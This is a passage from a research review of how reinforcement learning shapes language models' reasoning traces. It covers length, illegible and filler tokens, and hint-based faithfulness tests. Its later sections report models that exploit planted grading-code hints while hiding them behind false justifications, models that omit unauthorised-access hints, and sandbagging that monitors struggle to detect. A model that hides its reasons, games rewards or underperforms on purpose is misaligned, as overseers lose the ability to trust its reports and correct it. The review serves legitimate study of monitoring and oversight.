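This exceeds one half when p is greater than one third. The model stops after one symbol and guesses when p is 25%, but continues and gets the answer right when p is 40%. In the experiments, reinforcement learning on a small number of samples raised accuracy from chance to 100%, and responses grew from one token to 50.

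A shallow transformer could in principle calculate this product in a single pass, but ordinary training would need far too many examples to find the right weights. The written steps help because they are easier to learn. Limits on serial computation also make a model depend on its trace, but for a different reason.

The formal proof uses a reward that checks the whole chain, but many of the experiments check only the final answer. In those experiments, when reinforcement learning began too early, responses sometimes grew longer without the model learning to solve new cases, so length was not a reliable sign of success even in these experiments.

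Ordinary chat models also respond differently to the same reward. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers.

| Model and problems | Trace length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, MATH | 222 → 452 | 21.2 → 55.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | 218 → 454 | 14.0 → 38.3% |
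| Llama 3.2, MATH | 327 → 321 | 17.1 → 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, DeepScaleR | 355 → 295 | 10.1 → 28.6% |

Both models improved a great deal, but only Qwen's traces grew longer. Llama gained nearly as much on MATH with traces of about the same length as before, so Qwen's improvement may not have come from reasoning at greater length.

For long proofs, which a program cannot easily check, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also rewarded each trace by how probable it made a reference proof. Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. The models then predicted the proofs about as well as models trained to produce them without a trace.

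Before training, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less probable, so the covariance formula predicts the initial shrinkage. It doesn't explain why traces on ordinary mathematics problems recovered their length under the same kind of reward while the proof traces did not. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a long proof gives the model room to reason internally as it writes the answer. Extra rewards for length kept the traces longer but made the results worse.

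### When outcome rewards teach real steps

Longer responses can earn more reward without containing sound reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) identify conditions under which training on final answers does produce a step-by-step method.

In the task, the model sees a starting point and a scrambled list of arrows that form two separate chains of n points each. It must name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in one step, but a single-layer transformer can solve it by writing down one point after another.

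There is more than one way to do this. The model can walk straight to the end, or it can wander back and forth along the right chain for as long as it likes before arriving. Both methods can score close to 100%, because the reward depends only on which end the model reaches first. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, with enough easy examples, training leads to the direct walk. The time required grows as

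n² / (c · ε²)

where c is the share of training examples that start near the end of their chain, and ε is the chance of a wrong step that the trained model may still have. The resulting method also works on chains that require more steps than the training examples did.

To see why easy examples matter, consider what happens when the model loses its place and jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. By symmetry, it then has an even chance of finishing at either end. If h is the probability that this happens at least once, and S is the chance of success when it doesn't, then

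P(right) = (1 − h) · S + h/2

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model keeps its place with probability 0.8 at each step, always succeeds if it keeps its place throughout, and is right half the time otherwise. Two steps from the end, it is right 82% of the time. Fifty steps from the end, it is right 50.0007% of the time. If training improves each step from 0.8 to 0.81, the success rate rises by about 0.8 percentage points on the short problem and by about 0.0006 points on the long one. The model therefore has almost nothing to learn from if it sees only long problems, but it can learn a rule from short ones that also works on long ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that without easy examples, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

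The same formula may explain why training makes the direct route more likely even though the reward ignores length, since each unnecessary step is another chance to make a mistake. Traces can therefore become more efficient under a pure outcome reward, but only if extra text increases the risk of error, which a harmless sentence about a loan applicant's job does not.

The proof assumes that the model has a single layer and simplified attention, and that it starts out slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards. The proof also requires a particular mix of easy and hard examples, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of the proof. Their experiments relax most of the assumptions. In one, Qwen2.5-3B solved systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depended on others, and was rewarded based only on the answer and its format.

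| Training problems | Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Complexity 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
| Complexity 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

Training on hard problems alone scored 52.9%, so Ran-Milo and colleagues overstate the result when they say it fails entirely. The benefit of adding easier problems is still very large. To check that the gain did not come only from variety, they also kept the number of difficulty levels the same, and easy problems still helped. Training only on very simple problems did not work either.

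On a version with a single chain of variables, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the dependencies back from the target, then calculated forwards. These traces contain the working, unlike many of those in Yu and colleagues' puzzle experiments. Easy problems may help as expert traces did in those experiments, by making successful reasoning common enough to reward.

### Penalising length directly

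Developers often want shorter traces because each token costs time and money. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong response a reward of 0 and a right one

reward = 1 − α · σ((L − mean) / std)

L is the response's length. The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the strength of the penalty.

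Suppose correct responses to a prompt average 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 250, and α is 0.2. A correct response of 750 tokens receives a reward of 0.946, and one of 1,250 tokens receives 0.854. Even an extremely long correct response receives about 0.8, so a short wrong response never scores higher than a correct one.

Arora and Zanette trained distilled versions of R1 for 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the 7B model's responses on MATH fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy dropped by one point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME competition problems fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy dropped by two points. The strongest penalty they tried, an α of 0.4, shortened responses quickly but reduced accuracy more.

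The savings depended on problem difficulty. Compared with reinforcement learning without a penalty, an α of 0.2 saved 77% of tokens on the school problems in GSM8K but only 22% on AIME. When asked for 1 + 1, the original 7B model wrote more than a page, while a penalised model used only a few tokens. Most of the text on easy problems was evidently unnecessary. Part of the saving may also come from stating the same steps in fewer words.

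The penalty can become much stronger than intended in GRPO. Suppose every response to a prompt is right, and the length penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest response has an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

Normalising the rewards cancels α, the weight of the length penalty. However small the penalty, the shortest of several correct responses gets as much advantage as a correct response gets when only a quarter of the responses are correct. Without a penalty, a prompt whose responses are all correct would have no effect on training. When Arora and Zanette normalised rewards in this way, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left the normalisation out of their main experiments.

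Later work also suggests that the training method causes some of the accuracy loss seen under length penalties. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, simply cuts off responses that run too long. With changes to the training, including normalising rewards across the whole batch, it reduced output by more than 70% and was more accurate than all the earlier methods in its comparison. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that penalising length only in correct answers can make training more stable.

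Responses can shorten even without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette saw this on MATH and AIME with the penalty coefficient α set to zero. They suggest it happened because the distilled models had not yet been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy.

### Images, sound and document ranking

Mathematics problems often require several steps that depend on one another. Recognising something in an image may require no such steps, in which case outcome rewards do less to keep traces long. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a small model's responses to questions about images became shorter early in training while its accuracy improved. Rewarding length directly made the responses longer but not more accurate.

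Response length later grew in that experiment, but the researchers found that this required allowing fairly long responses, and they set the limit at 700 tokens. As with R1-Zero, the length curve depended partly on a limit the developers chose.

Response length in an audio reasoning task depended heavily on the reward design. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model in three ways. Responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, stayed stable in length under the paper's own reward, and grew uncontrollably when that reward's length penalty was removed. The stable version was also more accurate, so the near-empty responses under GRPO don't prove that reasoning was useless for the task. As in the puzzle experiments, the model may have learned to answer quickly because it had not found reasoning that worked better.

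*Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents by relevance. Rewards rose throughout training, but responses didn't become noticeably longer. The paper offers two explanations: the models had already learned to follow instructions and reason to some extent, and the ranking task may be too simple to benefit from long reasoning.

### What a length curve can show

Responses do not always lengthen during training as R1-Zero's did. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response from both Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B became shorter during training on programming tasks. In *Re²* (2026), by contrast, responses grew steadily under DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The researchers read a number of these responses and attributed the growth to more self-reflection, error correction and changes of approach.

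Starting length seems to account for some of this disagreement. R1-Zero began as a base model with no training in long reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 doubled its traces from about 220 tokens. The distilled R1 models began with thousands of tokens per response and became shorter, even without a penalty. Perhaps outcome training lengthens or shortens traces towards whatever length the task rewards. The pattern is only rough, because these experiments also differ in algorithms, problems and length limits.

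A model's average response length can also overstate how much text it needs to solve a problem. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked a reasoning model through about 55 steps of training on mathematics. Its average response fell from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct response found so far for each problem fell from an average of about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. The shortest length cannot rise as more responses are sampled, and a very short correct response may be a lucky guess. Even so, the model could apparently solve many problems with far less text than it usually wrote.

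A fall in length with no loss of accuracy shows that the model could manage with fewer tokens on those problems, but not whether it uses the ones that remain. The near-empty audio responses are easy to interpret, since an answer can't depend on reasoning that the model never wrote. The 6,300 tokens that remain in an average *ExpThink* response could be mostly calculation or mostly habit. To find out, researchers would have to cut or alter the traces, or train a second model to answer without them.

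## Illegible and scrambled traces: tests of whether the content matters

Some reasoning traces contain passages that no reader can follow, yet the model still reaches an answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models for such passages. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, but wrote their final responses in fluent prose. Claude models' traces were much more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible traces, and legibility declined on harder questions.

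Jose sampled three R1 traces for each of 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility, and R1 averaged 4.30. In a trace about how many organic products a reaction can give, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one, different fates" and gave the answer 2.

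Jose tested whether models needed the illegible text by cutting traces where they became illegible and making the models answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose takes as a sign that the illegible text contributes to performance.

The test shows that the models had not finished reasoning when their writing became strange, but not that they used the strange words to finish, because the cut also removes any readable reasoning that follows. Cutting a trace written in perfect English can also prevent a model from reaching its answer. In the truncation tests by Scalena and colleagues, for example, an early cut would usually have done this to gpt-oss-20b. A fairer comparison would cut legible traces at the same points.

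### A fault in the servers

The R1 scores depended on which company hosted the model. Jose had used a copy hosted by Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code on a copy hosted by Novita, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, with no trace scoring above 5.

The Novita copy also got fewer answers wrong, 29% compared with Targon's 40%. The gap was widest on the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, with 78% of Targon's answers wrong and 48% of Novita's. Both companies apparently served the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference. nostalgebraist concludes that the Targon copy was probably misconfigured.

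Jose found this convincing and replied that bad hosting had contaminated the results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The GPT-4o judge had also given poor scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar trouble with AI judges and with reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

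Jose still thinks the evidence that models get some use from illegible text is interesting, and suspects that the QwQ results depend less on the host. Illegible reasoning could also help a model, even if legible reasoning would have helped more. nostalgebraist's accuracy comparison does not rule this out, because it compares two copies of the model rather than the same trace with and without its gibberish.

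The contrast with Claude is also hard to interpret, because Claude's training doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, another LessWrong post, point out that Anthropic supervised its models' traces directly until recently, and that newer Claude models first trained on traces from older ones. Some think this supervision explains why Claude's traces are legible, while nostalgebraist suggests that starting from legible traces may be enough to explain it.

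### Three explanations and what they predict

Illegible text that isn't caused by a hosting fault could have several explanations. It could be residue that appeared alongside rewarded answers and that training never removed, like the leftover sentences in the loan analyses. It could be a private shorthand that carries intermediate results in a form readers don't recognise. Or its content might not matter, and the extra tokens might help only by giving the model more computation before it answers.

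These explanations predict different results when researchers interfere with the text.

| Explanation | Delete the text | Replace it with as many dots | Scramble it, or swap in text from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | No change | No change | No change |
| Private shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Extra computation | Accuracy falls | No change | Little change |

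Real results will be less clear, because one trace can contain all three and any edit puts the model in a situation it was not trained for. The 53% drop came from a form of deletion, so we cannot use it to distinguish shorthand from extra computation, even if we ignore its other problems.

The clearest case of residue comes from ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model. An appendix to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of apparently random tokens, unrelated to the text before them and mostly ignored in the text after them. The report attributes these bursts to sampling, which occasionally picks a very unlikely token. It still considers them a problem, because some of the affected traces end in a right answer, and training then makes the gibberish more likely.

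*State over Tokens* (2025) generalizes the shorthand explanation by proposing that reasoning tokens be treated as the stored state of a computation, regardless of what they mean in English. If so, a model under pressure to be brief might develop a dense code. *The unintelligibility is ours* tests this idea on DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty. On puzzles about the order in which animals appear, the model's sentences became clipped as the trace went on, and it abbreviated the animals' names.

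These abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". A sample passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model also sometimes switched to Chinese, and once wrote a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, an easy mistake for a person typing Chinese phonetically. The post concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes, not inventing a more efficient language. These observations are good evidence about the form of the shorthand, but an inefficient note can still hold a result that the model uses later.

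OpenAI's o3 is the hardest case to explain. Its traces include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The vestigial reasoning post's author commented that this looks like drift, since nothing rewarded o3 for continuing to write like a person. Another commenter, who had studied o3's traces, reported that most of the repetition appeared during later safety training, and that before then familiar words had gradually taken on new meanings but the text did not loop. If so, the repetitive passages may be residue from training, while the words with changed meanings may still carry content.

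### Can dots do the work of reasoning?

Extra tokens could help even when their text carries no information, because a transformer computes something at every position. At a dot, for example, the model can store partial results in its internal activations and use them at later positions. This lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it does not allow longer chains of dependent steps, which need a written result to build on.

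Early evidence mostly suggested that models can't use filler dots in place of reasoning. Lanham and colleagues saw no improvement in the model they tested, even when the dots ran as long as the longest reasoning trace sampled for the question. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, a 34-million-parameter model did benefit on 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, and its advantage over answering immediately grew with the length of the list. But the model needed training designed to teach it to use the dots.

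Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54 → 72% | not reported | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24% | 27 → 36% | 39 → 48% |
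| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61% | 18 → 36% | 31 → 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so Brauer and colleagues suppressed its ordinary reasoning by giving it an empty trace. They also cite earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked steps.

The dots held intermediate results. When a model had to add two facts, its activations encoded the first fact at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. The researchers then copied the activations at the dots from one question into another that needed a different fact. The model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in its ranking of possible next tokens.

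When the model solved the equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread the computation of a single forward pass over more positions rather than replace a written derivation.

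Extra computation cannot fully explain why filler helps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Many improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points, but the gain depended on the type of filler. For one Qwen model, the types that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples helped the most when it had five or ten. In one multiplication test, the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from accessing the question, so the model could not have used those positions to work on it.

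Baherwani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to try to strengthen the effect. The Qwen model developed strong preferences about what filler to write, but the filler had no lasting benefit at test time. The preference looks much like residue, and it arose from outcome-based training.

### How much filler can replace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a limit on what filler can do. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth can reach on it. If someone replaces a finished trace with dots, a restatement of the question or anything else that ignores what the trace said, the model is back to a constant number of passes. So

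accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

This holds for any transformer, however its developers trained it. If a model scores 95% on a task whose ceiling is 60%, replacing its traces must lower its score by at least 35 points.

One of He and colleagues' test tasks gives the model a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from a set of 60 rearrangements, and asks for the combined result. Without written intermediate results, accuracy on long sequences can be no better than guessing, or one in 60. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each step solved sequences of every length up to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. The same happened after reinforcement learning with GRPO, PPO or a third algorithm.

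The theorem is compatible with the gains from filler, since filler can raise accuracy only up to the ceiling. It also has little bearing on short problems. Even without a trace, the small transformers could handle sequences short enough for their layers, and models with more layers could handle longer ones. A large model probably has enough layers to solve Brauer and colleagues' equations without a trace, but nobody knows the ceilings for ordinary mathematics problems.

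### Maze solvers with the wrong traces

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the trace after training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, instead trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. The models had to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze, and each training example contained the maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell when the algorithm considered it and again when it finished with it. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step a model wrote.

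The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples. They trained one group on correct traces, a second on swapped traces, and a third on only mazes and paths. In the swapped data, each maze was followed by a search through a different maze and then by its own correct path. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 examples.

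| Model and test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same type as training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| From scratch, mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| From scratch, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, same type as training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

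For models trained from scratch, training on swapped traces helped about as much as training on correct ones, although the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. A private shorthand can't easily explain this, because a swapped trace contains no information about the right path and nothing in the training would have led the model to add any. The extra tokens may have helped by giving the models more computation. Alternatively, learning to predict A* searches may have taught the models about mazes in general, in which case the trace might be useless at test time. Making the trained models answer without a trace would distinguish these possibilities.

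The pretrained model, Qwen, behaved differently. Valmeekam and colleagues describe its results as largely consistent with the others because training on swapped traces greatly raised its score, from about 1% of mazes solved before this training. But training on paths alone raised the score at least as much. Correct traces, unlike swapped ones, helped substantially on the mazes with long corridors. The researchers note that Qwen may have trained on mazes before, which would explain its high score without traces.

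These results all come from supervised training, in which the model learns to copy the traces it sees. In a separate experiment, the researchers further trained the from-scratch models with GRPO, rewarding only the path. That experiment also included models trained on a second type of maze, which has scattered walls and can contain loops.

| Maze type and original traces | Correct paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths |
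|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6% | 97.1 → 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 → 99.5% | 0 → 0% |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1% | 81.1 → 43.4% |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 89.1 → 98.5% | 0 → 0% |

GRPO did not repair the swapped traces, and it made valid traces much less common in one of the two models with correct traces. Most of that model's improvement in finding correct paths came from solutions whose traces broke the rules of A*. Multiplying the columns shows that the share of all mazes with a correct path and a valid trace fell only from about 46% to 39%, while the share with a correct path and an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%.

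A trace that breaks a rule can still be useful, though. The check fails a trace at its first mistake, and the type of error that increased most was finishing with a cell the trace never listed as a candidate. A model could skip some of this bookkeeping and still be searching the maze.

### The dispute over reading traces as thought

Drawing on their maze studies, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers in *Position* to stop calling these tokens reasoning or thinking. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and that some passages may happen to be interpretable, but they object to relying on that interpretability. They report a study in which people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, trusted the answer more whether or not it was right. They recommend checking the solution itself.

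As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest viewing a trace as an addition to the prompt, PA, that the model has learned to write for a task T because

P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T)

This condition does not require PA to make sense to a reader. It describes the effect of outcome training well, but it is too general to show whether the content matters, since both a sound derivation and a string of dots can satisfy it.

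Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes researchers on both sides. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the chain of thought released with its proof about unit distances. However, the article notes that the released text was a rewritten summary, so outsiders can't check his claim against the original. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. All the researchers interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

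That reservation applies especially to the mazes. The models trained from scratch had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and had never read a human explanation. A large pretrained model begins reinforcement learning with words that already have meanings and many examples of people using them to solve problems. The Qwen3-8B results suggest that this difference matters. The maze studies show that a model can learn to solve problems while writing irrelevant traces, and that rewarding its answers won't correct those traces. Researchers would need to test existing reasoning models directly to find out whether they work this way.

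### Shuffling and deleting steps in larger models

He and colleagues ran such tests on open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using competition mathematics. Erasing the trace lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy by as much, but shuffling whole sentences barely lowered it. Models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern, even when their rewards were random.

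Shuffling a trace's tokens did damage even though it left the number of tokens unchanged, which counts against the idea that length alone matters. Shuffling its sentences did no harm, but the order of the steps may still have been essential while the model was writing them. A finished trace often states the answer, and the model can find that sentence wherever it is. For the same reason, when He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Jose's truncation test probably measured much the same thing.

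Deleting one step at a time usually has little effect. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal influence on their answers to mathematics questions. But *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing single steps revealed little, and attributes this to redundancy. If a trace states that 23 × 17 = 391 in two places, deleting either one changes nothing, although the model may need one of them. The share of steps that can be deleted individually therefore overstates how many can be deleted at once.

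Outcome training does not seem to make individual steps less necessary in general. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, and considerably more in R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks include classifying the sentiment of a sentence, for which a strong model hardly needs to write anything, and because OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw traces, so its steps must come from its visible response.

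Scalena and colleagues' progressive cuts avoid some of the redundancy problem. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the most important sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most important one. Traces in which the model first became confident of a different answer were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer, so some of the extra length reflected real changes in the model's answer.

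*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds that consequential steps are relatively rare and hard for a reader to pick out. In one geometry solution, for example, two self-checking remarks look equally important but are not. Language models that judged importance from the text did better than a simple baseline, and larger models did better than smaller ones, but all fell far short of the accuracy that noise in the measurements would allow.

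## Hint tests during training: does reinforcement learning make traces more or less informative?

Readers of an ordinary trace seldom know what determined the answer, so they can't tell whether the trace left out something important. A hint test avoids this problem because the researchers plant the cause themselves and know when it changed the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or invented metadata that included an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, which included the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

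When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For prompts like the one about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than traces that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

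### An early rise and a plateau

Chen and colleagues noticed that when a trace omitted the hint, the model had seldom used the trace to reach its answer. They guessed that training on harder problems would make the model rely more on its traces and therefore mention hints more often. To test this, they used outcome rewards to train an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems.

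Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on the MMLU test questions and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training did not raise it further. The race between explicit and implicit strategies described in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* would produce a rise followed by a plateau, but it does not predict the level of the plateau.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. In one environment, the hint was a snippet of grading code that contained the wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question about what increases cancer risk comes with a hint that the answer is fish, and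 the model writes a long argument for that answer.

The loan model behaved similarly, and there too one simple cue in the prompt determined the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not difficult enough to require a trace, and that leaving out the real reasoning may be harder for a model on tasks that do require one.

### How far the rate depends on the judge

Disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with the same six categories of hint. R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the difference could come from more explicit hints, changes to the hosted copy of R1, or a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

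He also scored the same traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
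| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), explains that phrase matching detects whether a trace mentions a hint, while the Sonnet judge checks whether the trace depends on it. For hints that cite a professor, phrase matching gives 97.3% and the Sonnet judge gives 53.9%.

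Comparisons within one training run that use the same hints and judge avoid much of this problem, so the trend in Anthropic's curve is better evidence than its absolute values.

### A score that counts false alarms

A disclosure rate has another weakness, which is that it ignores false alarms. A monitor that flags every trace would catch every influential hint and be useless. Recent studies therefore use a score called g-mean²:

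g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, which equals the square of their geometric mean, hence the name. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 hint-driven answers and wrongly flags 10 of 100 others, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags at random averages at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

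Models sometimes choose the hinted option by chance, and then there is no influence for the trace to show. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) describes OpenAI's correction for this. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without it. When the hint is present, it accounts for (60 − 15)/60, or three quarters, of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 60% of all the hinted answers given in that condition, its corrected sensitivity is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. The corrected specificity is the geometric mean of two rates, one for prompts without the hint and one for prompts where the model saw the hint but did not follow it.

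### OpenAI's frontier training runs

OpenAI used this score in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some are intervention tests, which include hint tests. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and check whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

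Most of the frontier models were fairly monitorable, though all scored very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model's traces reveal that it is trying to please the user. Scores rose as models reasoned longer.

OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute the smaller model needs a "monitorability tax". But it trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

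A monitor can also learn more by questioning the model afterwards, for example by asking whether it used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped most when the model's original reasoning was short. The extra information came mainly from the new trace the model wrote before replying, and much less from the reply.

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little, much like the curve in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. Training might limit the length of traces, steer the model away from kinds of reasoning that tend to precede low rewards, or let the wording drift because of random noise in the updates.

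One test, for sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), did seem to show a late decline. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the drop to noise. If a model answered a question wrongly in 12 of 30 attempts under normal conditions and in 14 of 30 when the prompt included the intervention, the original method counted this as sandbagging, although the difference is only about half its standard error. When an intervention has no effect, about half of the questions will meet this criterion by chance, and the monitor then scores worse for failing to find sandbagging that never happened.

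The new method uses 18 of the 30 attempts in each condition to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and calculates the score from the other 12. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of questions qualified, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it does not show that sandbagging would still have been visible in the traces.

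### Gains depend on the training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied which kinds of training produce the early rise. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, with GRPO for 800 steps on different sets of problems, rewarding only accuracy and format. The next table gives the average change in g-mean² on tests of science, programming and general knowledge.

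| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds mixed | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
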